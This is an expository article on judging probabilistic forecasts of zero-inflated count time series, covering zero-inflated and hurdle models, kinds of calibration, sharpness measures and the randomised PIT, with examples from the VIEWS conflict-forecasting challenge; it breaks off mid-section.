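# Calibration and Sharpness in Probabilistic Forecasts of Zero-Inflated Count Time Series

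## What is being forecast, and what do the extra zeros change?

A count time series records how many events happened in successive periods of equal length, such as deaths in armed conflict by month, sales of a spare part by day, or cases of a rare disease by week. In many such series zero is the usual value, and the other counts can be very large. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every count that might come next. Statisticians judge it by its calibration, which is how well those probabilities agree with what then happens, and by its sharpness, which is how concentrated the probabilities are. A large share of zeros complicates both judgements, by an amount that depends on where the zeros come from and how large the other counts can be.

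### Origin, horizon and predictive distribution

The count in period $t$ is $Y_t$. The forecast origin is the last period whose data the forecaster uses, and the horizon $h$ is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast. If the origin is $t$, the target is $Y_{t+h}$. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS) asked teams to forecast deaths from state-based conflict in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The data ended in April 2024, so that month was the origin, and the horizons ranged from three months for July 2024 to fourteen for June 2025.

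Out-of-sample evaluation means scoring a forecast only on outcomes that were not used to build it. One year of outcomes is little evidence, so the VIEWS organisers also requested forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, each using data up to October of the year before. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper on one of the entries, describes these past windows as mimicking the live task. But the outcomes for those years were already public, so a team could tune its model to them, which is impossible for months that have not happened yet. According to Hegre and colleagues, one team chose how many past months its model should use for each country by minimising its error on the test set.

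The object under evaluation is the predictive distribution. For counts it consists of a probability mass function $f$ and the cumulative function $F$ that follows from it:

$$f(y) = P(Y_{t+h} = y \mid \text{data up to } t), \qquad F(y) = f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(y).$$

Forecasters often use the term "density forecast", which comes from continuous variables; for counts it means the probability mass function $f$. The cumulative distribution function $F$ rises in steps, and when most of the probability is at zero, most of the rise happens at the first step, since $F(0) = f(0)$.

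In *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) call the mass function the most natural forecast for a count series. It is coherent, meaning that it puts probability only on values the series can take, and it keeps the information about the tail. A mean forecast might be 0.3 sales, which no day can have. A normal curve around 0.3 would be worse, because it would put much of its probability on negative sales.

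Many forecasters produce such a distribution by estimating the parameters of a count model and then treating the estimates as exact. Bayesian forecasters average over the possible parameter values, so the forecast also includes uncertainty about the parameters. With either method, the result can be a formula or a set of random draws. VIEWS accepted between 15 and 1,000 draws for each country and month, and the share of draws equal to $y$ estimates $f(y)$. With a thousand draws, this estimate cannot fall between zero and one in a thousand, which is a limitation when the events of interest are rarer than that.

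### What a single number leaves out

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trouble with point forecasts by comparing two predictive distributions for one month. The first puts 99% on no deaths and 1% on 120 deaths, and the second puts 40% on no deaths and 60% on one death. Both the journal version and the preprint give each distribution a mean of 1.2. This is correct for the first, since $0.01 \times 120 = 1.2$, but the mean of the second is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The means would be equal if the second distribution put 60% on two deaths instead of one.

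Their argument still holds after the correction. With two deaths in the minor clash, both forecasts have a mean of 1.2, so a relief agency that saw only the means would have no reason to treat the two places differently, even though one has a small risk of a massacre and the other has none. Medians do worse, because the median is 0 for the rare-catastrophe forecast and 1 for the minor-clash forecast, so a ranking by medians puts the place at risk of 120 deaths below the other. Infinitely many distributions share any given mean, and when a series has long runs of zeros and rare large counts, the mean describes almost no actual month.

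### Overdispersion, zero inflation and the hurdle

The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, $f(y) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda^y/y!$, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. Its mean and variance both equal $\lambda$, and its probability of zero is $e^{-\lambda}$. Real counts are mostly overdispersed, meaning that their variance is greater than their mean.

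Counts can be overdispersed because their rate varies. Suppose the counts are Poisson with rate $\mu V$, where $V$ is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. Ridout, Demétrio and Hinde (1998), in *Models for count data with many zeros*, give the mean of the counts as $\mu$ and the variance as $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$. When $V$ follows a gamma distribution, the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, whose probability of zero is $(1+\alpha\mu)^{-1/\alpha}$. Any such mixture has more zeros than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The Poisson probability of zero at rate $\lambda$, $e^{-\lambda}$, falls most steeply at low rates, so periods with a below-average rate add more zeros than periods with an above-average rate remove.

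Zero inflation adds the zeros directly. Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, imagined a production process that drifts between a perfect state, in which defects are all but impossible, and an imperfect state, in which they follow a Poisson distribution. With probability $\omega$ for the perfect state, the zero-inflated Poisson distribution is

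$$P(Y=0) = \omega + (1-\omega)e^{-\lambda}, \qquad P(Y=y) = (1-\omega)\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^y}{y!} \quad (y \ge 1).$$

Lambert's data came from a soldering experiment at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Of 675 areas on circuit boards, 81% had no defects and 5.2% had nine or more. The most complex Poisson regression she fitted, which accounted for the type of board surface, the amount of solder and the size of the openings, predicted 71% and 3.7%, underestimating both shares. A Poisson distribution has only one parameter, its mean, and lowering the mean enough to match the zeros would have reduced the predicted share of areas with many defects even further.

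The zero-inflated Poisson has mean $\mu = (1-\omega)\lambda$ and variance $\mu + \frac{\omega}{1-\omega}\mu^2$. Ridout and colleagues point out that this variance has the same form as that of the varying-rate model, with $\omega/(1-\omega)$ in place of $\alpha$. A forecaster who looks only at the mean and variance of a series therefore cannot tell whether extra zeros or a varying rate produced them.

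The hurdle model splits the problem differently. It first settles whether the count is zero, and only for the positive counts does it use a Poisson distribution with the zero cut off and the rest scaled up to sum to one:

$$P(Y=0) = \pi_0, \qquad P(Y=y) = (1-\pi_0)\,\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^y}{(1-e^{-\lambda})\,y!} \quad (y \ge 1).$$

With $\pi_0 = \omega + (1-\omega)e^{-\lambda}$, the hurdle model is the zero-inflated Poisson under another parameterisation. The two differ once explanatory variables enter, because the regression models $\pi_0$ in the hurdle and $\omega$ in the mixture. A hurdle can also produce fewer zeros than the Poisson, which the mixture with $\omega \ge 0$ cannot. Machine-learning forecasters find the hurdle convenient because each part can use any method. One VIEWS entry used a classifier to predict whether any deaths would occur and a separate model to predict how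 many. The classifier's output determined the proportion of zeros among the entry's draws.

Errors in modelling the zeros also affect the rest of the forecast. *Modelling excess zeros in count data* (Haslett, Parnell and colleagues, 2020) shows this with root counts from 270 apple shoots. Almost all the shoots given eight hours of light a day rooted, but only about half of those given sixteen hours did. With a single zero parameter for both light regimes, the simplest hurdle model and Lambert's mixture both misestimated the share of zeros in each group and the mean counts.

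Ignoring extra zeros can also distort estimates of how a time series changes. *Dynamic Count Models with Flexible Innovation Processes for Irregular Maritime Migration* (Zens and Bijak, 2025) simulated series of 400 periods in which the underlying level followed a random walk and each period had a 10% chance of an extra zero. A model without zero inflation severely overestimated how much the level moves from one period to the next, because it could explain a sudden zero only as a sharp drop in the level followed by an immediate recovery. Forecasts from such a model are too wide even for periods with no zeros nearby. This happened even though the simulated series had far fewer extra zeros than conflict or spare-parts data.

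### Structural and sampling zeros

Zeros in the mixture can be divided into structural zeros, which are inevitable, and sampling zeros, which occur by chance. Ridout and colleagues give the example of disease lesions on plants. A plant may have no lesions because it is resistant, which is a structural zero, or because no spores happened to land on it, which is a sampling zero. For deaths in conflict events, *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (Abebe, Seid and colleagues, 2025) counts a peaceful demonstration as a structural zero and a violent clash in which nobody happened to die as a sampling zero.

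Some zeros belong in neither class. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), on airline bookings, treats a cancelled flight as a period without exposure, because nobody could have bought a seat and the zero carries no information about demand. If the airline has closed a fare to new bookings, sales may be zero even though customers wanted that fare. Counting either kind of zero toward $\omega$ would misrepresent demand, because these zeros result from the timetable or the booking system.

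For a single observed zero, the model yields only a probability that it is structural, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{structural} \mid Y=0) = \frac{\omega}{\omega + (1-\omega)e^{-\lambda}}.$$

With $\omega = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 5$, the probability that an observed zero is structural is 0.998, so the label is nearly certain. With $\omega = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ it is 0.55, little better than a coin toss. The labels also depend on the choice of model. In a hurdle model every zero is structural, as *A Comparison between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models* (2023) notes for counts of infectious disease. Yet without explanatory variables the Poisson hurdle and the zero-inflated Poisson can be the same distribution. Two forecasters may then issue identical probabilities while disagreeing about what every zero means. Outcomes cannot show which of them is right, so evaluation has to rely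 on the probabilities, and explaining the zeros requires knowledge of the subject.

### Inflated relative to what?

A count series is zero-inflated when it has more zeros than a reference distribution implies. A Poisson series with a mean of 0.1 has zeros in about 90% of its periods but is not zero-inflated. The reference distribution is usually the Poisson, though Ridout and colleagues allow any discrete distribution. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* recommends removing the periods in which no sale was possible, then comparing the observed share of zeros with the share that a well-fitted count model implies.

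In practice, the choice of model often rests on a rougher test. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026), which forecasts weekly counts of events from the GDELT news database, uses a zero-inflated model whenever at least 65% of a series' training values are zero. A plain Poisson series with a mean of 0.43 would meet that threshold, so the rule can detect frequent zeros but not whether there are more than an ordinary count model would predict. The rule may still do little harm, since the extra-zero probability in a zero-inflated model can be estimated as close to zero.

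Whether data count as zero-inflated can depend on the reference distribution, as the data of Abebe and colleagues show. Each observation is a single event, so the data are not a time series, but the same arithmetic applies to one. Of 14,271 events, 52.4% caused no deaths; the mean was 5.28 and the variance 1,338.63. A Poisson distribution with that mean would have zeros in about 0.5% of cases. A negative binomial with the same mean and variance would have them in about 89%, so the data have too few zeros relative to it. Abebe and colleagues, however, found significant zero inflation relative to both Poisson and negative binomial regressions that accounted for event type, season and location. Their comparison is better, because a few events with up to 1,172 deaths account for much of the raw variance. Still, a claim that a series is zero-inflated means little without the reference distribution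 and the method used to match it to the data.

Statisticians disagree about whether models need explicit extra zeros. Haslett and colleagues report that David Warton, in a 2005 comparison across 1,672 measures of species abundance, saw little need for them once the model allowed for overdispersion, but they also cite studies that found the opposite. The choice matters for forecasting because, as they note, the two kinds of model change different probabilities. A zero-inflated Poisson raises only the probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the positive counts unchanged, while an overdispersed distribution such as the negative binomial raises the probabilities of low counts generally and of counts in the upper tail.

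### Four forecasters of one series

If each count in an artificial series is drawn independently from a zero-inflated Poisson distribution with extra-zero probability $\omega = 0.8$ and Poisson mean $\lambda = 5$, then on average four in five counts are extra zeros and the rest scatter around 5. The overall mean is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and the variance is $1 + 4 \times 1^2 = 5$. Only 0.7% of counts equal the mean.

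Four forecasters each issue their own predictive distribution for this series and repeat it every period. The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution. The Poisson forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with the correct mean of 1. The negative binomial forecaster issues a negative binomial distribution with the correct mean and variance, which requires $\alpha = 4$. The all-zero forecaster assigns probability 1 to a count of zero.

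| Forecaster | Mean | Variance | P(0) | P(1 to 7) | P(at least 8) | P(at least 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 5 | 0.801 | 0.172 | 0.027 | 0.000045 |
| Poisson | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.00001 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Negative binomial | 1 | 5 | 0.669 | 0.306 | 0.025 | 0.0036 |
| All-zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries follow from the formulas above. The probability of zero is $0.8 + 0.2e^{-5} = 0.801$ under the ideal forecast and $(1+4)^{-1/4} = 0.669$ under the negative binomial. The probability of a count of at least 8 is 0.133 under a Poisson distribution with mean 5, and the ideal forecast probability is a fifth of that, or 0.027.

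All the forecasters except the ideal one closely resemble forecasts in the VIEWS contest. The organisers included an all-zero forecast among their benchmarks, and one team submitted negative binomial distributions fitted to each country's history. The Poisson forecaster corresponds to a team that supplied only a single number, which the organisers turned into a Poisson distribution with that mean. They warned that this probably understated the uncertainty. For the series here, even a team that submitted the exact mean would be assigned a probability for counts of 8 or more that is about 2,600 times too small. If the periods are months, such a count occurs about once in three years, but the Poisson forecast implies one about every 8,000 years.

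The negative binomial forecaster is much harder to fault. Its mean and variance are exact, and its probability of at least 8 is nearly so, but other parts of its distribution are wrong. It gives a count of exactly 1 a probability of 0.134, twenty times the true figure, because the negative binomial declines smoothly from zero, while the true distribution has a gap between zero and the cluster around 5. Its tail is also too long. It forecasts a month with 15 or more events about once in 23 years, but the true rate is roughly once in 1,800 years. Twenty years of monthly data would expose the error at zero fairly easily, with about 192 empty months where the forecast implies 160. They would be little help in detecting the error in the tail, because even if the negative binomial were right, there would be a roughly 40% chance of no count of 15 or more in that time.

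## What do calibration and sharpness mean, and why is calibration put first?

The negative binomial forecaster's errors are failures of calibration, so evaluators can find them only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so evaluators can compute it before they observe any outcomes.

### From the prequential principle to the 2007 paradigm

A probabilistic forecast is a distribution, but the outcome is a single number, and evaluators never observe the distribution that produced it. In 1984 A. P. Dawid proposed the prequential principle, which says that evaluators should use only the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, regardless of how the forecasts were made. To apply it he suggested the probability integral transform (PIT), which for a continuous variable is $F(Y)$, the predictive cumulative probability at the observed value. An ideal forecaster's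 PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point and half fall below its median. With counts, $F$ jumps at each possible value, so the PIT values are no longer uniform. Evaluators can restore uniformity by drawing the PIT uniformly at random from the interval that $F$ jumps across at the observed count.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay made the PIT popular among economists in 1998. As Machete (2012) recounts in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, they argued that no scoring rule ranks incorrect forecasts in a way that suits every user. But every user prefers the true distribution, whatever their loss function, so Diebold, Gunther and Tay proposed testing directly whether forecasts match it. If one-step-ahead forecasts of a series are ideal, their PIT values are uniform and independent of one another.

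Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed that forecasters who are far from ideal can also have uniform PIT values. They proposed instead that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasters whose probabilities agree with the outcomes, a user should prefer the one whose distributions are most concentrated.

Calibration is put first because any forecaster can make a distribution sharper without learning anything about the future. The all-zero forecaster issues the sharpest possible distribution, with all its probability on a single count, but it is wrong in a fifth of the periods in the artificial series. Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, notes that an expert can also report intervals that are too narrow in order to look more skilful, and that intervals meant to contain 90% of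 the outcomes may contain only half of them.

### Kinds of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues suppose that in each period $t$ nature picks a distribution $G_t$, the forecaster issues $F_t$, and the outcome is a random draw from $G_t$. The ideal forecaster has $F_t = G_t$ every time. Three weaker requirements apply to averages over a long run of $T$ periods:

$$\text{probabilistic:}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\big(F_t^{-1}(p)\big) \to p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

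$$\text{marginal:}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t(y) \ \text{ and } \ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t(y) \ \text{ have the same limit for every } y$$

$$\text{exceedance:}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t^{-1}\big(F_t(y)\big) \to y \quad \text{for every } y$$

Probabilistic calibration means that outcomes fall below the forecaster's $p$-quantile in a share $p$ of the periods, which is equivalent to uniform PIT values. Marginal calibration means that the average forecast matches the long-run frequencies. If a forecaster's probabilities of zero average 80% over many months, about 80% of those months should have a count of zero. Exceedance calibration takes each period's forecast probability of an outcome at or below a threshold $y$, finds the value at which the true distribution reaches that probability, and requires these values to average $y$. It is of little use for counts, because their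 cumulative distribution functions are step functions without a proper inverse. Even for continuous variables, Gneiting and colleagues found no obvious way to check it against data.

Because all three requirements concern averages, errors in different periods can cancel. Auto-calibration prevents this by conditioning on the forecast itself:

$$P(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

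On all the occasions when the forecaster issued one particular distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. Threshold calibration requires less. For each threshold $k$, it conditions only on the forecast probability of a count up to $k$:

$$P(Y \le k \mid F(k)) = F(k).$$

At $k=0$, this means that 90% of the months given a 90% chance of a zero count do have a count of zero, even if their forecasts differ widely about larger counts.

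Gneiting and Resin (2021) showed in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that auto-calibration implies probabilistic, threshold and marginal calibration, and that threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. Threshold calibration also guarantees uniform PIT values for continuous distributions that meet some technical conditions, but not for counts. They constructed a threshold-calibrated forecast of a variable with three possible values for which the PIT values are not uniform.

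A forecaster of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a month will be empty, does not face these distinctions. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that for such outcomes uniform PIT values are equivalent to auto-calibration. A third possible value is enough to break the equivalence. In their example the counts are 0, 1 and 2, and the forecaster issues two distributions equally often:

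| Forecast P(0), P(1), P(2) | True P(0), P(1), P(2) |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 |

The forecaster always puts the chance of a zero at one half, but the true chance is never one half. The PIT values are still exactly uniform, because the excess of zeros under one forecast offsets the shortage under the other. The forecaster also passes a threshold check at zero, since half of all outcomes are zeros. The error appears only at $k=1$, where the second forecast gives a probability of 3/4 to a count of at most 1 and the true probability is 5/8. A conflict forecaster would make this kind of mistake by giving calm and tense countries the same chance of peace and distinguishing them only by the possible size of a clash.

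### Calibrated without being ideal

The simulation that led Gneiting and colleagues to their proposal used a continuous variable. In each of 10,000 periods, the simulation drew a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, written $N(\mu, 1)$. The ideal forecaster knew $\mu$. The table shows four of the competing forecasters, including the sign-biased forecaster from Gneiting and colleagues' theoretical examples.

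| Forecaster | Forecast | Uniform PIT | Marginal | Auto | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(\mu,1)$ | yes | yes | yes | 3.29 |
| Climatological | $N(0,2)$ | yes | yes | yes | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of $N(\mu,1)$ and $N(\mu\pm1,1)$ | yes | no | no | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | $N(\mu+\tfrac12,1)$, $N(\mu-\tfrac12,1)$ or $N(\mu,1.69)$ | nearly | no | no | 3.62 |
| Sign-biased | $N(-\mu,1)$ | no | yes | no | 3.29 |

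Hamill's forecaster is named after Hamill, who wrote a 2001 paper on weather forecasts. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student aims half a unit too high, another aims half a unit too low, and the third issues distributions that are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the cumulative distribution of the PIT values departs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. Sampling error in 10,000 forecasts can be larger than that, so the histogram of PIT values looks flat. Comparing the average forecast with the observed frequencies reveals the problem, because the average forecast is too spread out.

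The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the long-run distribution of the outcomes every time, but is still auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore define an ideal forecaster relative to an information set, and the climatological forecaster is ideal when nothing is known about the current period.

The ideal forecaster of the artificial count series is climatological in this sense, because the series' history does not help predict which periods will have extra zeros. Suppose an informed forecaster knows in advance which periods these are. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to a zero in four periods out of five, and issues a Poisson distribution with mean 5 in the remaining one. Both forecasters are auto-calibrated, so no calibration check based on forecasts and outcomes will separate them, however long the series. The paradigm separates them by sharpness, since the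 informed forecaster's distributions have an average variance of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, while the climatological variance is 5.

### Measuring sharpness when most counts are zero

Gneiting and colleagues measured sharpness by the variance in their theory and by the width of central prediction intervals in practice. Machete prefers entropy, which for counts is

$$H(f) = -\sum_y f(y)\log f(y).$$

It is zero when one count has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more counts. The values below are for the artificial series. The entropy uses natural logarithms, and the informed forecaster's values are averages over periods. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

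| Forecaster | Variance | Entropy | Width of 50% interval | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, from history alone | 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 6 |
| Poisson | 1 | 1.30 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 1.26 | 1 | 5 |
| All-zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | 1 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Measured by variance, the Poisson forecaster is five times as sharp as the ideal forecaster, who issues the true distribution. Measured by entropy, the ideal forecaster is sharper, because the true distribution has 80% of its probability on a single count. The ranking by interval width depends on the level. Among the first three forecasters, the ideal forecaster has the narrowest interval at the 50% level and the Poisson forecaster the widest, but at the 90% level the order is reversed. Machete warned that the choice of level can decide which of two asymmetric distributions looks sharper. Zeros make this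 problem worse, because an interval can have zero width until its level is high enough to include positive counts.

The two forecasts with a mean of 1.2 deaths, from the VIEWS organisers' corrected example, show how the measures differ. The first gives a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none, and has a variance of 143 and an entropy of 0.06. The second gives a 60% chance of two deaths and otherwise none, and has a variance of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.67. Variance depends on how far apart the possible counts are, so the small chance of a massacre accounts for almost all of the first forecast's variance. Entropy depends only on the probabilities and would be the same if the 1% chance were of a single death. The first forecast's central 90% interval is zero to zero, which omits the massacre. An evaluator interested in rare large counts therefore learns little from the entropy or the interval,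 while the variance is little help in judging forecasts for ordinary months.

The all-zero forecaster has the best possible value in every column, so no choice of measure removes the need for calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) generalises the sharpness principle by replacing sharpness with resolution, which is how much outcomes differ between occasions with different forecasts. A forecast that never changes has no resolution, however sharp it is. However, evaluators need outcomes to measure resolution, whereas they can measure sharpness from the forecasts alone.

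The average width of prediction intervals can also mislead. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals have an average width of 1.4, but the width is 0 in four periods out of five and 7 in the other. For forecasts whose spread varies this much, Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the interval widths. An evaluator also can't check a stated variance by collecting all the forecasts that share it and comparing it with the variance of their outcomes. Gneiting and Resin point out that even the ideal forecaster fails this check. In the normal simulation, every ideal forecast has variance 1, but the outcomes taken together have variance 2 because the means differ from period to period.

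A forecast's sharpness can be compared with that of the climatological forecast, which is the long-run distribution of outcomes. Machete made this comparison for Bank of England inflation forecasts, using entropy as the measure and 44 forecasts for each horizon. At horizons of four quarters or more, every Bank forecast had higher entropy than the long-run distribution of inflation, so the Bank was less precise than a forecaster who ignored current conditions. The Poisson forecaster of the count series is also less sharp than the climatological forecast, with an entropy of 1.30 against 0.93.

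### Can a calibrated forecaster be sharper than the ideal one?

Maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads towards the truth only if no calibrated forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that this holds for any "sufficiently calibrated" forecaster, but left open what would be sufficient.

Marginal calibration does not make a forecast informative, even when the forecast is also sharp. In the artificial count series, a forecaster could draw a number at random from the long-run distribution each period and predict it with certainty. The average of these forecasts would match the observed frequencies, and each would have zero variance, but none would contain any information about the period ahead.

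Uniform PIT values are not enough either. One counterexample in the 2007 paper has quiet and turbulent periods, both with true distributions centred on zero. If the true standard deviations are 0.25 and 1, the forecaster overstates the first as 0.40 and understates the second as 0.79, with the shapes of the forecast distributions chosen so that the errors cancel in the PIT. The average variance is 0.39 for the forecasts and 0.53 for the true distributions. Turbulent periods dominate an average of variances, so understating their spread makes the forecasts look sharp overall. A series with long quiet spells and rare violent ones is prone to the same pattern.

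Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, nevertheless claimed a proof that uniform PIT values suffice when sharpness is measured by variance. The argument assumes that a PIT value carries no information about the period it came from, which is true only if the PIT is uniform in every period separately. Machete reports that Pal produced a counterexample a year later.

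The 2007 paper did prove the inequality for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. If such a forecaster's PIT values are uniform, the variance of the forecast is at least the average variance of the true distributions, and the two are equal only if the true means never change. In the count series, for example, the climatological variance of 5 is the sum of the informed forecaster's average variance, 1, and the variance of the mean as it moves between 0 and 5, $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 25 = 4$.

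Gneiting and colleagues did not know whether a forecaster whose distributions vary could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal one. An example that Gneiting and Resin devised for another purpose, to show that these two properties together do not imply auto-calibration, settles the matter. With the counts 0, 1 and 2, the forecaster issues three distributions equally often:

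| Forecast P(0), P(1), P(2) | True P(0), P(1), P(2) |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

The average variance is 0.625 for the forecasts and 0.66 for the true distributions, so the forecaster is sharper than the ideal one by variance. It is less sharp by entropy, which is 1.04 for the forecasts and 0.84 for the true distributions. Entropy is not a more reliable measure in general. Machete gives a continuous example, with uniform PIT values, in which the forecaster is sharper than the ideal one by entropy but less sharp by variance.

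Auto-calibration does suffice, as Tsyplakov proved with the help of proper scoring rules. These are penalties $S(F,y)$ whose expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true distribution. Write $S(F,F)$ for the penalty that forecast $F$ would incur on average if outcomes really followed $F$. This is a measure of spread. It equals the entropy if the penalty is the log score, and the variance if the penalty is the squared error of the mean. The proof has three steps:

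1. For an auto-calibrated forecaster, outcomes do follow $F$ whenever the forecast is $F$, so the average penalty equals the average of $S(F,F)$.
2. The ideal forecaster is auto-calibrated too, so the same is true of the ideal distribution $G$.
3. The ideal forecaster has the lowest expected penalty of all forecasters with the same information, so the average of $S(G,G)$ cannot exceed the average of $S(F,F)$.

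The same reasoning shows that a forecaster with more information can be at least as sharp as one with less, if both use all they know.

Threshold calibration is enough when spread is measured by the sum of $F(k)(1-F(k))$ over all thresholds $k$, which is half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast. At each threshold the forecast reduces to a calibrated yes-or-no forecast, and Tsyplakov's argument applies to each of these.

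The theorem does not cover interval width, and zeros provide a counterexample. The forecaster who knows only the history of the artificial series has a 50% interval of zero width. The informed forecaster's 50% interval runs from 3 to 6 in the active periods, and its average width across all periods is 0.6. Both forecasters are auto-calibrated, so a user who compared only their 50% intervals would choose the one with less information. At the 90% level, the informed forecaster has the narrower intervals, with an average width of 1.4 against 6.

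### Is a separate criterion of sharpness necessary?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the simulation behind the 2007 proposal was unrealistic because $\mu$ is independent from one period to the next. The past therefore contains no information about the future, and the climatological forecaster's PIT values are independent as well as uniform. In most economic series the past is informative, and a forecaster who ignores it will usually have serially correlated PIT values, which the independence check of Diebold and his colleagues can detect. Mitchell and Wallis replaced the simulation with a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two, and found that existing methods could tell the competing forecasts apart. In the working-paper version, they concluded that a subsidiary criterion of sharpness is unnecessary.

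Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, replied that calibration is about conditioning on information, and that independence is only one consequence of it. Even ideal forecasts have dependent PIT values when they are made several periods ahead, as the VIEWS forecasts are at three to fourteen months. A forecaster who ignores useful information from outside the series, such as fighting in a neighbouring country, can still have independent, uniform PIT values. Tsyplakov also constructed a series in which each value is a complicated function of the previous one plus a little noise. Ordinary PIT tests do not reject the climatological forecast of this series, although a far better forecast exists. Comparing average scores reveals the difference, but only when the better forecast is available for comparison.

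He also conceded part of the objection, agreeing that a proper scoring rule already combines sharpness and calibration in one number and that exact auto-calibration, which his proof depends on, may be impossible to achieve in practice.

Tsyplakov later reran a version of the autoregression in which the past is only weakly informative, and the results give some support to each side. The ideal forecaster had the best average log score in about two thirds of the series of 150 observations and in 98.6% of the series of 1,500. With 150 observations, a test of the difference in scores detected that the climatological forecaster was inferior to the ideal one in only 46% of the simulations. A monthly series takes twelve and a half years to reach that length. The methods that Mitchell and Wallis trusted do work, but they may need more data than many series contain.

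A user who took "subject to calibration" literally, and discarded every miscalibrated forecaster before comparing sharpness, could also end up with the worse forecaster. In the 2007 simulation, the climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated and Hamill's is not, yet Hamill's has the better average log score, 1.52 against 1.75 (lower is better). Putting calibration first is sound advice for diagnosing a forecast, since it prevents unjustified sharpness from counting as skill, but Gneiting and colleagues themselves use proper scoring rules to rank imperfect forecasters.

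### The probability of the count that occurred

Neither calibration nor sharpness directly measures the probability that a forecaster gave to the count that occurred. This probability may be called the focus of the forecast. The log score uses nothing else, and statisticians call such a score local. When the count in the artificial series is 5, the ideal forecaster gave it a probability of 0.035, the negative binomial forecaster 0.018, the Poisson forecaster 0.003 and the all-zero forecaster 0. The all-zero forecaster has the highest focus of the four when the count is 0.

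For an auto-calibrated forecaster, the average log score equals the average entropy in the long run, so focus adds nothing. Without auto-calibration, the two averages can differ. The sign-biased forecaster of the normal simulation is exactly as sharp as the ideal one, but its expected log score is 3.42 instead of 1.42 because it concentrates probability in the wrong places. The forecaster with three distributions for the counts 0, 1 and 2 has an expected log score of 0.97, below its forecasts' entropy of 1.04, so the outcomes receive somewhat more probability than its own distributions imply.

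The argument for judging forecasts by focus alone is that the realised count is the only evidence a period provides, so probabilities for counts that did not occur should not affect the assessment. But focus ignores how far a forecast was from the realised count. If 120 people die, a forecaster who was certain of 119 deaths and one who was certain of none have the same focus, although only the first forecast would have prompted a relief agency to prepare.

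## How is calibration checked when most outcomes are zero?

The ordinary PIT of a count is not uniform even when the forecast is exactly right, because $F$ rises in jumps. For the ideal forecaster of the artificial series, $F(Y)$ is 0.801 in every period with a count of zero and higher in every other period. A ten-bin histogram of these values would have none in the first eight bins, 89% in the ninth and 11% in the tenth.

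### The randomised PIT

The randomised PIT, a random point in the jump at the observed count, has the formula

$$u = F(y-1) + v\,[F(y) - F(y-1)], \qquad v \text{ uniform on } (0,1), \quad F(-1)=0.$$

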